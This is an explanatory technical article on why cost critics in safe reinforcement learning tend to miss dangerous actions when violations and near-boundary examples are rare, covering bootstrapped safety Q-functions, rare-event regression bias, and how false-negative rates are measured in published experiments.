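# Class imbalance and sparse boundary data in training cost critics for safe reinforcement learning

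## What does a cost critic learn, and from what data?

A cost critic is a learned function that estimates how much constraint violation will follow if an agent takes a given action in a given situation, such as how likely a robot is to fall or a car is to leave the road. Safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents under safety rules, uses these critics to block dangerous actions, replace them with safer ones, or penalise them during training. The critic learns from recorded experience, which usually contains few accidents. Researchers call this class imbalance. The data may also contain few close calls, situations in which a slightly different action would have changed the outcome. A critic trained on such data tends to rate dangerous actions as safe.

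### The constrained problem

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent is in a state s (for a walking robot, its joint angles and speeds), takes an action a (motor commands), receives a numerical reward r, and arrives in a next state s′. Its policy, π, is the rule that picks actions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses the same letters, with Q for a function that estimates the long-run value of an action and γ for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later events. A transition is one recorded step, from state and action to next state. Many algorithms keep past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random batches from it.

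Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost c. In the simplest case c is 1 on a step that violates a safety constraint and 0 on every other step. The agent must collect as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost under a budget κ. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, write the common version of the problem as:

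maximise E[Σ γᵗ·rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ·cₜ] ≤ κ

Here E means the average over everything that might happen under the policy, and the sums run over future time steps t. (Their version also keeps the policy close to the behaviour in a fixed dataset, because they train without any new interaction.)

The cumulative cost critic estimates the discounted sum of costs from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. This sum can exceed 1, and with γ = 0.97 it is about 33 for an agent that violates the constraint on every step. Limiting the sum bounds total violations but, as Keswani and colleagues note, does not explicitly address violations at individual states.

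### The safety Q-function

The safety Q-function is a cost critic with a narrower job. It outputs the discounted probability of a future violation, so its value always lies between 0 and 1. Two robotics papers from 2020 gave it the form that much later work builds on. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, started from the observation that a failure is easy to recognise once it has happened (the robot is on the floor, the cube has left the hand), while the conditions leading up to it are hard to write down. They therefore gave the agent only a yes-or-no failure signal, ended the episode at each failure, and let the critic work backwards from there. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, adopted the same critic. It satisfies the recursion:

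Q(s,a) = c + (1 − c)·γ·E[Q(s′,a′)]

The c on the right is the cost of the current state. If that state already violates the constraint, c is 1, the second term is zero and the value is 1. Otherwise c is 0 and the value is γ times the average value at the next step, taken over the next states s′ that the environment might produce and the next actions a′ that the policy might choose. The factor (1 − c) removes everything after a violation because the episode ends there.

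The critic is a neural network, and training adjusts it to shrink a squared error on each stored transition:

loss = ( Q(s,a) − [ c + (1 − c)·γ·Q̄(s′,a′) ] )²

The expression in square brackets is the target. Q̄ is the target network, a delayed copy of the critic that keeps the target from shifting with every update. Using the critic's own estimate for the next state in the target is called bootstrapping. Only a transition with c = 1 has a target based entirely on the observed outcome. Every other target is an earlier estimate multiplied by γ. Information about a collision therefore spreads backwards through the data one transition at a time, helped by the network's generalisation between similar states.

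Suppose γ = 0.97 and the agent is certain to violate the constraint 10 steps from now. Unrolling the recursion gives a value of 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74. If the violation has a 50% chance, the value is half that, about 0.37. A certain violation 76 steps away has a value of 0.97⁷⁶, just under 0.1.

Users of a critic set a threshold and treat any action valued above it as unsafe. The threshold and the discount factor together determine how far ahead the system can detect a guaranteed failure. With a discount of 0.97 and a threshold of 0.1, even a perfect critic would let through an action that leads to guaranteed failure 76 steps later. In practice the distance can be very short. Srinivasan and colleagues used a default discount of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1, so the value of a guaranteed failure falls below the threshold at seven steps. In their maze task, Thananjeyan and colleagues used a discount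 of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, which lets through a guaranteed collision three steps away. They kept the discount low because raising it too far spread high risk values across most of the map, and the critic no longer separated safe places from unsafe ones.

Some newer critics replace the discount with a fixed time limit. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) label each recorded state of a simulated four-legged robot by whether the episode ends in failure within a fixed number of steps, and train the critic on those labels as an ordinary classifier.

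The value also depends on the policy. Under the recursion, an action is unsafe if a violation follows when the agent continues with the policy under consideration. A cautious action therefore looks dangerous in data where a reckless policy chose the next one. Srinivasan and colleagues found that, for this reason, a critic trained on all data from the start of learning, including the random early behaviour, could become too pessimistic. They instead trained the critic on a small, separate buffer of recent trajectories.

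### What happens when the critic misses a danger

The most direct use of a cost critic is to filter actions. Srinivasan and colleagues sample several actions from the policy, discard those whose estimated risk is above a threshold, and choose among the rest. If none passes, the agent takes the action with the lowest estimated risk. If the critic wrongly rates a dangerous action below the threshold, the agent may take it.

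Their paper proves that a filtered policy keeps its discounted failure probability below the threshold, assuming that the critic is exact for every state and action it was trained on and that the training data cover the states and actions the agent meets later. Scarce failures undermine both assumptions. The method still reduced falls in experiments, even though the assumptions did not hold perfectly. A simulated quadruped was pre-trained at 0.3 metres per second, where falls were tolerable, and then had to run at 0.4. It fell around 5% of the time while learning, and the same algorithm without a critic fell about three times as often.

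Recovery RL uses the critic to switch between two policies. A task policy pursues the reward, and a recovery policy, trained to reduce the critic's value, takes over whenever the value of the proposed action exceeds a threshold. If the critic assigns an unsafe action a value below the threshold, the task policy stays in control when the recovery policy should take over.

The third approach uses the critic in the training objective, adding λ·(E[Q(s,a)] − ε) to the loss that the policy minimises. Here ε is the threshold and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a penalty weight that grows while the average estimate is above ε and shrinks while it is below. If the critic underestimates the cost of an unsafe action, the penalty does not push the policy away from that action, and the policy may learn to prefer it if its reward is high. Low estimates also reduce λ, which weakens the penalty on actions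 that the critic rates correctly.

### The critic as a classifier

With a threshold, the critic classifies each action as safe or unsafe, which gives four possible outcomes. Here "unsafe" is the positive class, just as "positive" in a medical test means that the disease is present.

| | Critic rates the pair unsafe | Critic rates the pair safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly unsafe pair** | Caught danger (true positive) | Missed danger (false negative) |
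| **Truly safe pair** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct pass (true negative) |

The false-negative rate is the share of unsafe state-action pairs that the critic rates as safe, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe pairs that it rates as unsafe. Suppose 200 of 10,000 pairs are unsafe, and the critic rates 50 of those as safe and 300 of the 9,800 safe pairs as unsafe. The false-negative rate is then 25% and the false-alarm rate is about 3%. The critic is right on 96.5% of all pairs, but this accuracy barely reflects the 50 misses because they are only 0.5% of the total.

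Lowering the threshold rules out more unsafe actions, but also more safe ones. Srinivasan and colleagues showed how this changes behaviour in a small navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits. At a threshold of 0.2, the agent went straight between the pits, even though random noise disturbed its movements. At 0.05, it took the long way round.

Papers differ in which class they count as positive, so their error rates are comparable only after checking the labels. Keswani and colleagues label feasible (safe) steps as 1, so their "false-positive rate" is the share of unsafe steps that the critic classified as feasible. This is the false-negative rate in the table above, and their "false-negative rate" is the false-alarm rate. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) instead labels unsafe pairs as 1. Usage can also be inconsistent within a single paper. Ju and colleagues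 label safe states as 1, yet they write that replaying stored failures helps to reduce "false negatives". Under their labels, that would mean fewer safe states flagged as dangerous, but the passage is plainly about missed failures.

### Two different shortages

Violations are rare in most data because people try to avoid them. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent needs many examples of unsafe behaviour to learn what to avoid, but generating them is itself unsafe. One solution is to collect the examples in advance. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected their pre-training data by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle, or by adding noise to a robot arm's movements when it came close to a stack of blocks. Even in data built to contain accidents, violating transitions were a minority: 363 of 20,000 in the block task (1.8%), 455 of 8,000 in one navigation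 task (5.7%), and 3,466 of 20,000 in a maze that the agent observed through images (17%).

The method can work with few recorded violations. In the block task it still performed well with 1,000 pre-training transitions, which at the same proportion would include only about 18 violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded whether the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred, which roughly separates dangers the critic detected from those it missed. The recovery policy was active for 95% to 98% of violations in the block task, but for none on a physical surgical robot working from camera images, although 649 of the robot's 6,000 pre-training transitions (11%) contained violations. The tasks differ too much for a clean comparison, and the measure counts a danger as detected even if the critic detects it too late to prevent the violation. Still, the share of violations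 in the data evidently does not by itself determine how good the critic will be.

Where the examples lie also matters. The boundary is the set of states or actions at which the true answer changes from safe to unsafe. For example, a car heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 40 metres to stop. With 41 metres left the driver can still wait a moment before braking, but with 39 it is too late. A dataset might hold thousands of cars that braked at 100 metres and thousands that were still at full speed at 5. It would contain many crashes, but a critic trained on it could place the boundary almost anywhere between those distances. To place it accurately, the critic needs samples close to it on both sides, including both last-moment escapes and narrow failures.

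Too few violations in the data bias the critic's estimates towards "safe", while too few examples near the boundary can cause misses or false alarms, depending on how the network fills the gap. Data made up mostly of failures can bias a critic towards "unsafe", and Luo and colleagues report that theirs starts out pessimistic for that reason. The remedies also differ, because replaying the same crashes more often adds no new examples at 39 or 41 metres. Srinivasan and colleagues targeted the boundary during pre-training by choosing actions whose estimated risk was just below the threshold.

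Experiments do not always separate a shortage of violations from a shortage of samples near the constraint boundary. Keswani and colleagues tested what they call limited coverage of the constraint boundary by retraining on the 20% of trajectories with the lowest total cost. This removes violations but may leave plenty of samples near the boundary, since a low-cost run in a task with a speed limit could well stay just under the limit. The retrained agent had a normalised cost of zero on all three tasks, though on one of them, a hopping robot, its return was 0.27, compared with 0.83 when trained on the full data. These figures measure the agent's behaviour, not the retrained critic's false-negative rate, and an overly cautious agent can avoid violations even if its critic is poor.

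## Why do rare violations make a cost critic predict safety?

Class imbalance does not change the answer that a cost critic should give. Take a single state-action pair and suppose that a violation follows it a fraction p of the time. If the critic outputs q for that pair, its average squared error there is:

p·(1 − q)² + (1 − p)·q²

This loss is smallest at q = p, the true risk. A million extra safe examples of other pairs would shrink this pair's weight in the total loss but wouldn't change the q that minimizes its own loss. With unlimited data, a network flexible enough to fit every pair separately, and training that runs until the loss stops falling, the critic would learn the true risk whether violations made up half of the replay buffer or a thousandth of it.

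Small outputs can also be correct. Suppose gusts of wind push a drone into a wall 3% of the time when it flies close to the wall and 0.01% of the time elsewhere. A perfect critic outputs 0.03 and 0.0001. A threshold of 0.5 classifies both as safe, while a threshold of 0.01 separates them. Lowering the threshold helps whenever the critic ranks the pairs correctly but gives them all low values. It does not help when the critic ranks a dangerous pair below safe ones, because any threshold that catches the dangerous pair also catches those safe pairs.

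Real critics fall short of this ideal partly because they learn from few failures, and the number of failures matters more than their share. *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* (Allison, 2012) compares three datasets with 2% events. Twenty events in 1,000 cases are a problem, 200 in 10,000 may be enough, and 2,000 in 100,000 are plenty. By the same logic, a million-step buffer with 1,000 violations (0.1%) can be more informative than the block-task data in Recovery RL, which had 363 (1.8%).

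Limited network capacity can also make a critic predict safety. Suppose 1% of the pairs are unsafe and have a target value of 1. A critic that gives every unsafe pair a value of 0 adds 0.01 to the average squared error. A critic that overstates the risk of every safe pair by 0.1 adds 0.0099. These two mistakes add nearly the same loss, although only the first misses the unsafe pairs. A network that cannot fit every pair can therefore get the unsafe ones wrong with little increase in its average loss.

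### The average comes first

An untrained network gives roughly the same output for every input. If that output is 0.5 and 1% of the training labels are 1 (violations), each safe example at first pulls the output down as strongly as each violation pulls it up, but there are 99 safe examples for every violation. The output falls until the pulls cancel at 0.01, where 99 safe examples each pull down with a strength of 0.01 and one violation pulls up with a strength of 0.99. After that, further progress depends on telling the inputs apart.

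Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) studied this early phase in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*. The optimal constant solution is the single output that minimises the loss when a learner ignores its input. For squared error, it is the average label. The researchers proved that deep linear networks (simplified networks whose learning can be solved exactly) learn this solution first if they have bias terms, which are adjustable constants added inside the network, and the data meet certain symmetry conditions. Such a network learns the strongest pattern in the data fastest, and that pattern is the part all examples share. Convolutional networks trained on images of handwritten digits went through the same phase, as did people who learned a similar task over three days.

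Bias terms are not the only cause of this phase. Convolutional networks without them still moved towards the average label on ordinary digit images, because the images resemble one another. The tendency disappeared when Rubruck and colleagues placed each class on its own part of a larger image, so that no two classes overlapped. A robot's states also resemble one another, so a cost critic probably goes through this phase too, though Rubruck and colleagues did not train one.

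Several studies of classifiers describe how the rare class then catches up. In the experiments of *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026), the share of rare-class examples that the network classified correctly fell to 0% in the early passes through the data before it rose, and the loss on those examples mostly grew before it shrank. The dip was small when the imbalance was mild. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) attributes the delay to competition between the classes, because a step of gradient descent that lowers the total loss can raise the loss of the rare class. The delay matters most when training is short. According to *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025), training for the standard few hundred passes tends to favour the majority class.

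These results come from fixed datasets with fixed labels. The problem is harder in many safe reinforcement learning systems, because the policy starts using the critic's estimates before they are accurate.

The choice of output and loss can slow learning further. Suppose the network ends in a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and trains on squared error. The sigmoid is nearly flat close to 0, so at an output of 0.01, a missed violation produces a gradient at the sigmoid's input about 50 times smaller than it would under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

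Bootstrapping changes the constant itself. A safety Q-function that gives the same value q to everything must satisfy its own recursion, q = p + (1 − p)·γ·q, where p is now the share of violating transitions. Solving for q gives:

q = p / (1 − (1 − p)·γ)

With γ = 0.97 and 0.1% violations, q is about 0.03, so a critic that has learned only the average rates everything as safe at a threshold of 0.1. With 1% violations, q is about 0.25, and the critic rates everything as unsafe at the same threshold. The rating switches at about one violating transition in 300, or one in 31 with the lower default discount of 0.7 that Srinivasan and colleagues used. Such a critic therefore errs towards predicting safety when violations are rare relative to the discount and the threshold, and can err the other way when they are not. Its estimate starts low in both cases, because the first constant it learns is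 p, and rises only as the target network catches up.

### Batches without a violation

Each update uses a random batch of transitions from the buffer. If 0.1% of the transitions in the buffer are violations, the chance that a batch of 256 contains none is 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 77%. The chance is about 8% if 1% are violations, and about 97% if 0.01% are.

Batches without violations make the critic's training signal noisier, but they don't bias training by themselves. If 0.1% of the buffer is violations, one that turns up in a batch of 256 has a weight of 1 in 256, about four times the share of violations in the buffer. Over many batches, this makes up for the batches with none. The critic gets on average three or four updates in a row without an accident, then one in which a single accident represents all of them. That accident may be a skid, while most accidents in the buffer are head-on collisions.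 The 2022 theoretical analysis found more generally that when training uses random batches, the direction of the gradient is noisier for the rare class than for the common one. A small learning rate averages out much of the noise but also makes the rare class take longer to learn.

Violations can become a smaller share of the buffer as the policy improves, and Ju and colleagues warn that a safety predictor may then forget failures it had already learned.

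A batch without violations can still be informative if it contains steps from shortly before a crash. Their targets are high if the critic has already learned that the crash is dangerous. Otherwise, they look like any other safe step.

### Passing the signal backwards

If a buffer of 100,000 transitions contains one recorded ten-step run-up to a crash, batches of 256 will include any particular transition about once every 390 updates. The cost signal moves back one transition at a time, so it would need about 3,900 updates to cover the ten steps if the critic learned each transition separately, from a single draw. Generalisation between similar states shortens this, often by a lot. But each draw corrects only part of an error and the target network lags behind the critic, which both lengthen it.

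Errors also build up along the way. Suppose the value at the crash is exactly 1, and that at every earlier step the network settles 10% below its target, perhaps because safe neighbours pull it down. With γ = 0.97, the true value 10 steps before a certain crash is 0.74 and the estimate is 0.26. Twenty steps before, the true value is 0.54 and the estimate is 0.07, which a threshold of 0.1 rates as safe. A modest error at each step has become a missed danger. (Algorithms that pick the lowest of several noisy estimates push the values down further, for a reason unrelated to imbalance.)

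*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) maps the predictions of cost critics across the road in a simulated driving task. The critic that learned from a cost signal only at the moment of failure predicted high cost at the final unsafe configuration and almost none elsewhere, even in states where the car was already dangerously close to other vehicles. When the costs were instead spread over the preceding steps, the critic's predictions rose gradually as the car approached traffic. These maps are consistent with the cost signal failing to travel back to earlier states, but they don't establish that cause, because a network that smooths too much could produce a similar pattern.

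Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, separate the two sources of error in a related setting. They train teams of agents inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the next state and the cost of each step. They prove that the gap between real and simulated cost is the sum of two errors: the error in the predicted cost of each step, and the error in predicting where the team goes next, counted by its effect on the remaining cost. With their discount of 0.99 and 14 simulated steps, the worst-case gap is

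13.1·ε_c + 83.2·c_max·ε_P

where ε_c bounds the average cost error, ε_P the average error in the next state, and c_max is the length of the range in which costs lie. In 17 of 18 runs the simulator under-predicted real cost. The shortfall was about a third on two tasks they report in detail, a StarCraft battle and a simulated running robot. In the StarCraft battle the average error in the immediate cost, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel, was under 1% of the real cost, so it explains little of the shortfall. The error in predicting the next state pointed the right way to explain it.

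This is only indirect evidence about rare violations, because the system is not a bootstrapped safety Q-function and costs were common in its data. But it shows that a learner's average error in the immediate cost can be close to zero while the learner still underestimates future cost.

### Smoothing across the boundary

Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. This makes it harder for them to predict risk near the boundary, where the true risk changes abruptly. For the car from the earlier example, which needs 40 metres to stop, the risk jumps from 0 to 1 at that distance.

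Suppose, as a rough model of a smooth network, that the critic's estimate at each distance is the fraction of recorded cars within 5 metres of it that crashed. Suppose also that the data contain 50 safe examples for each metre above 40 and one crash for each metre below. At 38 metres, where a crash is certain, the critic averages over 7 metres with 7 crashes and 3 metres with 150 safe stops, so its estimate is 0.04. With a threshold of 0.1, the critic rates the car as safe until it is about 36.5 metres from the wall, although a crash is certain from anywhere below 40 metres.

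With equal numbers of examples on both sides of the boundary, the same smoothing gives the opposite error. The estimate passes 0.1 at 44 metres, so the critic raises false alarms over the last 4 metres of the safe zone. Smoothing blurs the boundary, and the imbalance shifts the estimated boundary into the unsafe side. More examples close to 40 metres would allow averaging over a narrower range.

Some inputs lie outside the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight image and text datasets and found that predictions tended to move closer to the optimal constant solution as inputs became less like the training data. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals inside the network, so the bias terms, which do not depend on the input, dominated the output. Some inputs did not follow this pattern, including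 adversarial ones, which are designed to fool a network.

If cost critics behave in the same way, a critic trained on rare violations will default to a low value on unfamiliar inputs. This is an inference, since Kang and colleagues tested no critics and studied high-dimensional inputs such as images, whereas a robot's state may be a short list of numbers. By the same reasoning, a critic trained mostly on failures would default to "unsafe", which is consistent with the initial pessimism that Luo and colleagues saw in their critic. Kang and colleagues used this tendency deliberately in a classification task, choosing the rewards so that the best constant output was to decline to answer.

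In practice, the critic often gets new inputs because it has to evaluate actions that are missing from its training data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes this problem in safety filters for robots. The standard method trains the critic on a buffer of data collected by a separate safety policy, which is trained only to avoid failure. If the task involves a bag on a table, that policy may never grasp the bag. The filter must later evaluate actions such as dragging the bag, and the critic has probably never trained on similar ones.

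### The bias in regression on rare events

Political scientists met a version of this problem in data on wars. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give the example of 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries, of which 1,042 (0.34%) were at war. Researchers usually analyze such data with logistic regression, which models the log-odds of an event as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant called the intercept. King and Zeng argue that this method underestimates the probability of rare events, even in samples of thousands.

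Their intuition is that a large sample of non-events shows precisely how far the non-events extend, while the most extreme event in a small sample usually falls short of the true extreme. In the braking example, suppose crashes are equally likely at any distance between 0 and 40 metres. The crash furthest from the wall starts at 33 metres on average in a sample of five crashes, and at 39.6 metres in a sample of 100. Safe stops are plentiful right down to 40 metres. A line drawn between the two groups therefore usually falls below 40 metres, inside the unsafe zone, and the fewer the crashes, the further inside it tends to be.

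For a model with one input whose weight is already known, King and Zeng approximate the bias in the estimated intercept as

(π̄ − 0.5) / (n·π̄·(1 − π̄))

where n is the number of observations and π̄ is the average probability of an event. For rare events this is close to −1/(2k), with k the number of events. Twenty events lower the estimated odds by about 2.5%, and two events lower them by about 22%. The share of events has dropped out of the simplified formula, which agrees with Allison's point that the count is what matters.

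They also identify a second effect, which comes from ignoring uncertainty about the model's weights. The usual method uses only the single best estimate of the weights. Averaging over all plausible weights gives a higher probability whenever the estimated probability is below one half. In their simulations with 20,000 observations and 0.15% events (about 30 events), the largest gap between the standard and corrected estimates averaged 1.8 percentage points. This gap does not measure the error of either method.

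*Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2017) limits what can be concluded from this. Standard logistic regression with an intercept always produces an average predicted probability equal to the observed share of events, so if some predictions in its own sample are too low, others must be too high. The corrections raise the average. Firth's method, a penalty that removes most of the small-sample bias in the weights, works in the simplest case like adding half an observation to every cell of a table. With 5 events among 100 people in one group and 1 among 5 in another, the standard estimates are 5% and 20%, and Firth's are 5.4% and 25%. The average rises from 5.7% to 6.4%. King and Zeng's preferred correction raises the average above the observed share by exactly twice as much as Firth's. They knowingly accepted this bias in return for a smaller typical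 error.

The disagreement is partly about whether weights or probabilities matter. *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression* reports simulations by Leitgöb in which Firth's method gave nearly unbiased weights even with few events, while King and Zeng's method overcorrected slightly in samples below 200. But unbiased weights can still give biased probabilities, and a threshold on a critic applies to probabilities.

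The evidence that the result carries over to neural networks is weak. King and Zeng guessed that models with more parameters, such as neural networks, "will likely generate bigger effects", but they did not test any. *On the Importance of Firth Bias Reduction in Few-Shot Classification* (2021) comes closer, but it still concerns a logistic model. Few-shot classification means learning a category from a handful of examples, and its standard logistic classifiers have the same small-sample bias, which shrinks in proportion to one over the sample size.

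A cost critic is a harder case than a regression for two reasons. First, regression theory assumes independent observations, but the steps before a crash are closely related, so the effective number of failures is closer to the number of crashes than to the number of dangerous steps. Second, a critic's average prediction is less closely tied to the observed event rate. A bootstrapped critic's targets are built mostly from its own earlier estimates, so if those are too low, matching the targets on average does not correct them. The regression result is therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of the effect in cost critics, but not to its size.

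### A cost model with no violations in its data

In the extreme case, a cost model's data contain no violations of some particular kind. Shmueli and Shperberg illustrate the consequences with a deliberately small example in which an agent with a cost budget of zero chooses once between two actions.

| | Reward | True cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe action** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Unsafe action** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

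The agent maximises reward minus λ times predicted cost, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. In this design, λ depends on the cost the agent actually incurs, not the predicted cost. This should be safer, because a low prediction cannot make λ shrink.

With an accurate model, the unsafe action would score 1 − λ, and the agent would switch to the safe action once λ exceeded 1. The model in the table predicts no difference in cost between the two actions, so the unsafe action scores 1 and the safe action scores 0 for every value of λ. Each time the agent takes the unsafe action, it incurs a real cost of 1 and λ rises by a fixed step. λ grows without limit, but the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action.

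A cost prediction that is too small but above zero is a milder problem. If the model gave the unsafe action a cost of 0.01, the agent would still switch once λ passed 100, though getting there would take about a hundred times as many violations. Shmueli and Shperberg's full method avoids this delay when the model underestimates every cost by the same factor, because the method rescales its cost estimates before using them. Underestimating costs more in some states than in others can still distort the policy.

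The example leaves out the real violations an agent produces when it keeps taking the unsafe action. If these enter the training data, the model can learn from them, but it will learn quickly only if a few new violations can soon outweigh a buffer full of safe steps. An agent trained only on a fixed dataset can't correct the model this way, since its own violations never reach the data.

Their experiments did not reproduce this complete failure to predict violations. In the StarCraft battle, where the budget was zero losses, agents trained with λ fixed at 0 lost 5.28 cost units per battle on average, while agents whose λ followed the real cost lost 2.05, so the predicted costs did influence the policy. But costs averaging about two per battle are not rare, so the test provides little evidence about a cost model with almost no failures to learn from.

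Shmueli and Shperberg identify positive-cost recall on the states that the policy visits as the property that protects against the counterexample. This is the share of truly costly state-action pairs to which the model assigns a positive cost, or one minus the false-negative rate for a threshold just above zero. Average error can be low even when this recall is zero. If one visited pair in 1,000 has a cost of 1, the rest have a cost of 0, and the model predicts 0 for all of them, the average error is only 0.001. Recall must be measured on visited states because a policy trained to maximize reward moves towards costly actions that the model predicts to have zero cost. In the two-action example, the agent always chooses the unsafe action, so the average error on the pairs it visits is 1, the largest possible.

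## How often do trained critics miss unsafe actions, and how is that measured?

To measure a critic's false-negative rate, researchers run the agent and record the critic's value at every step. They then label each step as unsafe if a violation followed and as safe if none did. The rate is the fraction of unsafe steps that the critic rated as safe.

Suppose an episode of 200 steps contains one violation, at step 150. Steps 1 to 150 are unsafe and steps 151 to 200 are safe. If the critic's value rose above the threshold at step 120 and stayed there until the violation, the critic caught 31 unsafe steps and missed 119. Its false-negative rate is 79%, although it flagged the danger 30 steps before the violation. How bad the critic is depends on whether 30 steps were enough to avoid the violation.

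### What a hindsight label measures

Like the value of a safety Q-function, the hindsight label depends on the agent's later actions. When the car that needs 40 metres to stop is 60 metres from the wall, a critic that rates "keep driving" as safe is right in the sense that the car can still stop. If the driver then brakes at 35 metres and crashes, the hindsight label for the 60-metre step is "unsafe", and the critic's rating counts as a miss even though the crash came from braking too late. Hindsight labels can also produce false alarms. A drone that flies close to a wall on a gusty day usually doesn't hit it, so a critic's warning of the danger is usually counted as wrong.

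Researchers could separate these effects in a simulator by restarting from the same state many times and counting how often a violation follows. This estimates the true risk under the policy but takes much more computation. Such repeated restarts are rarely possible on a physical robot.

Studies also differ in how far ahead their labels extend. In *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2023) predicted from camera images whether a simulated racing car would be safe a fixed number of steps later. Their label covers only that later moment, so a car that left the track and returned before then counts as safe. Ju and colleagues compared their critic for a four-legged robot with SafeFall, a fall predictor with a shorter prediction horizon. To make the comparison fair, they scored both only on the last five steps of each episode. A fall is easier to predict from that close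 than from a hundred steps away, so rates from such a test can't be compared with rates from whole episodes.

In that comparison, SafeFall rated more of the unsafe episodes as safe than the researchers' own critic did, particularly when they disturbed the robot on uneven ground, but their critic raised more false alarms. Because the two critics balanced misses against false alarms differently, a lower threshold for SafeFall might have closed some of the gap. A cleaner test would compare misses with both thresholds set to give the same false-alarm rate.

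### Rates on five simulated tasks

The clearest published figures come from Keswani and colleagues, who tested the hazard critic in their offline method. The critic estimates the worst future violation if the agent acts as well as it can from then on, and a value above 0 means "unsafe". They ran the trained agents and labelled every step by whether any cost occurred in the rest of the episode. A cost means the agent broke a speed limit in the velocity tasks, left a safe region in the circle tasks, or did either in the drone task. The error rates below are relabelled so that "unsafe" is the positive class.

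| Task | Steps | False-negative rate | False-alarm rate | Passed steps with no later violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DroneRun** | 4,000 | 25.7% | 32.4% | 94.4% |
| **AntCircle** | 9,333 | 22.1% | 31.2% | 89.7% |
| **CarCircle** | 6,000 | 12.5% | 21.9% | 97.0% |
| **AntVelocity** | 20,000 | undefined | 9.2% | 100% |
| **SwimmerVelocity** | 20,000 | undefined | 20.3% | 100% |

On the two velocity tasks, the agents committed no violations, so there were no unsafe steps to miss. The 100% in the last column would be the same for a critic that judged every action safe. The test does not show whether the critic kept the agents safe or the agents never came near a violation.

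On the other three tasks, the critic passed between an eighth and a quarter of the unsafe steps. It wrongly flagged an even larger share of the safe steps, so it had not simply learned to call everything safe.

The hindsight labels explain part of this. The critic's estimate is based on good behaviour from the next step on, while the label records what the agent did, so Keswani and colleagues point out that their error rates reflect the agent's later actions as well as the critic.

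The measured false-negative rate also depends on how the agent uses the critic. At each step the agent draws 16 candidate actions, filters them much as Srinivasan and colleagues' agent did, and takes the one with the highest estimated reward among any that pass. An executed action can therefore count as flagged only when all 16 candidates failed the check. If the critic rejects a dangerous candidate and the agent safely takes another, the data show only an ordinary safe step. In the extreme case, a critic could block 99 of 100 dangerous proposals, let the last one through, and have a measured false-negative rate of 100%.

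The table therefore shows only how often the critic failed to flag steps that led to a violation. To measure what share of all dangerous proposals the critic would let through, researchers would also have to test the rejected proposals in a copy of the simulator.

### How a critic can look 94% right and miss a quarter of the dangers

The last column for DroneRun shows that no violation followed 94.4% of the steps that the critic passed, a figure the paper calls precision. This is consistent with the false-negative rate of 25.7%, which comes from the same counts.

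The paper doesn't give the number of unsafe steps, but its three rates determine it. Let u be the share of unsafe steps. The critic passed 67.6% of the safe steps and 25.7% of the unsafe ones, so:

0.676·(1 − u) / ( 0.676·(1 − u) + 0.257·u ) = 0.944

Solving gives u ≈ 0.135, or about 540 of the 4,000 steps. The rest of the table follows:

| DroneRun | Critic flagged | Critic passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
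| **Unsafe steps** | about 401 | about 139 | about 540 |
| **Safe steps** | about 1,121 | about 2,339 | about 3,460 |

The critic missed 139 of the 540 unsafe steps, about a quarter, but these misses make up only 5.6% of the 2,478 steps it passed. Passing every step would have given a precision of 86.5%, the share of safe steps in the data. The critic raised precision by only eight points, and it flagged 38% of all steps to do so, most of them wrongly.

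Precision also changes with the share of unsafe steps, even if the critic doesn't. With the same two error rates, precision would be 99.6% if 1% of the steps were unsafe and 72% if half of them were. Mao and colleagues resampled their test data so that safe and unsafe examples were equally common. Precision measured on such data is a poor guide to precision in use, where accidents are much rarer. The false-negative rate avoids this problem because it is calculated only from unsafe cases.

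### How many failures a measurement needs

A critic that has caught every danger so far may still miss some. If its true false-negative rate is p, the chance that it catches n independent unsafe cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. A critic that caught all 30 of its unsafe test cases could still have a false-negative rate of up to about 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 unsafe cases with no misses. Safe cases don't help, however many there are, so the 40,000 steps from the two velocity tasks above give no information about the false-negative rate.

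The standard error of the 25.7% depends on how many independent cases it is based on. The step counts in the table are consistent with 20 episodes per task, the number Keswani and colleagues used in their main results. If so, the 540 unsafe steps on DroneRun came from at most 20 episodes, and possibly as few as three. The standard error would be about 2 percentage points if all 540 steps were independent, but about 10 if there were only 20 independent cases.

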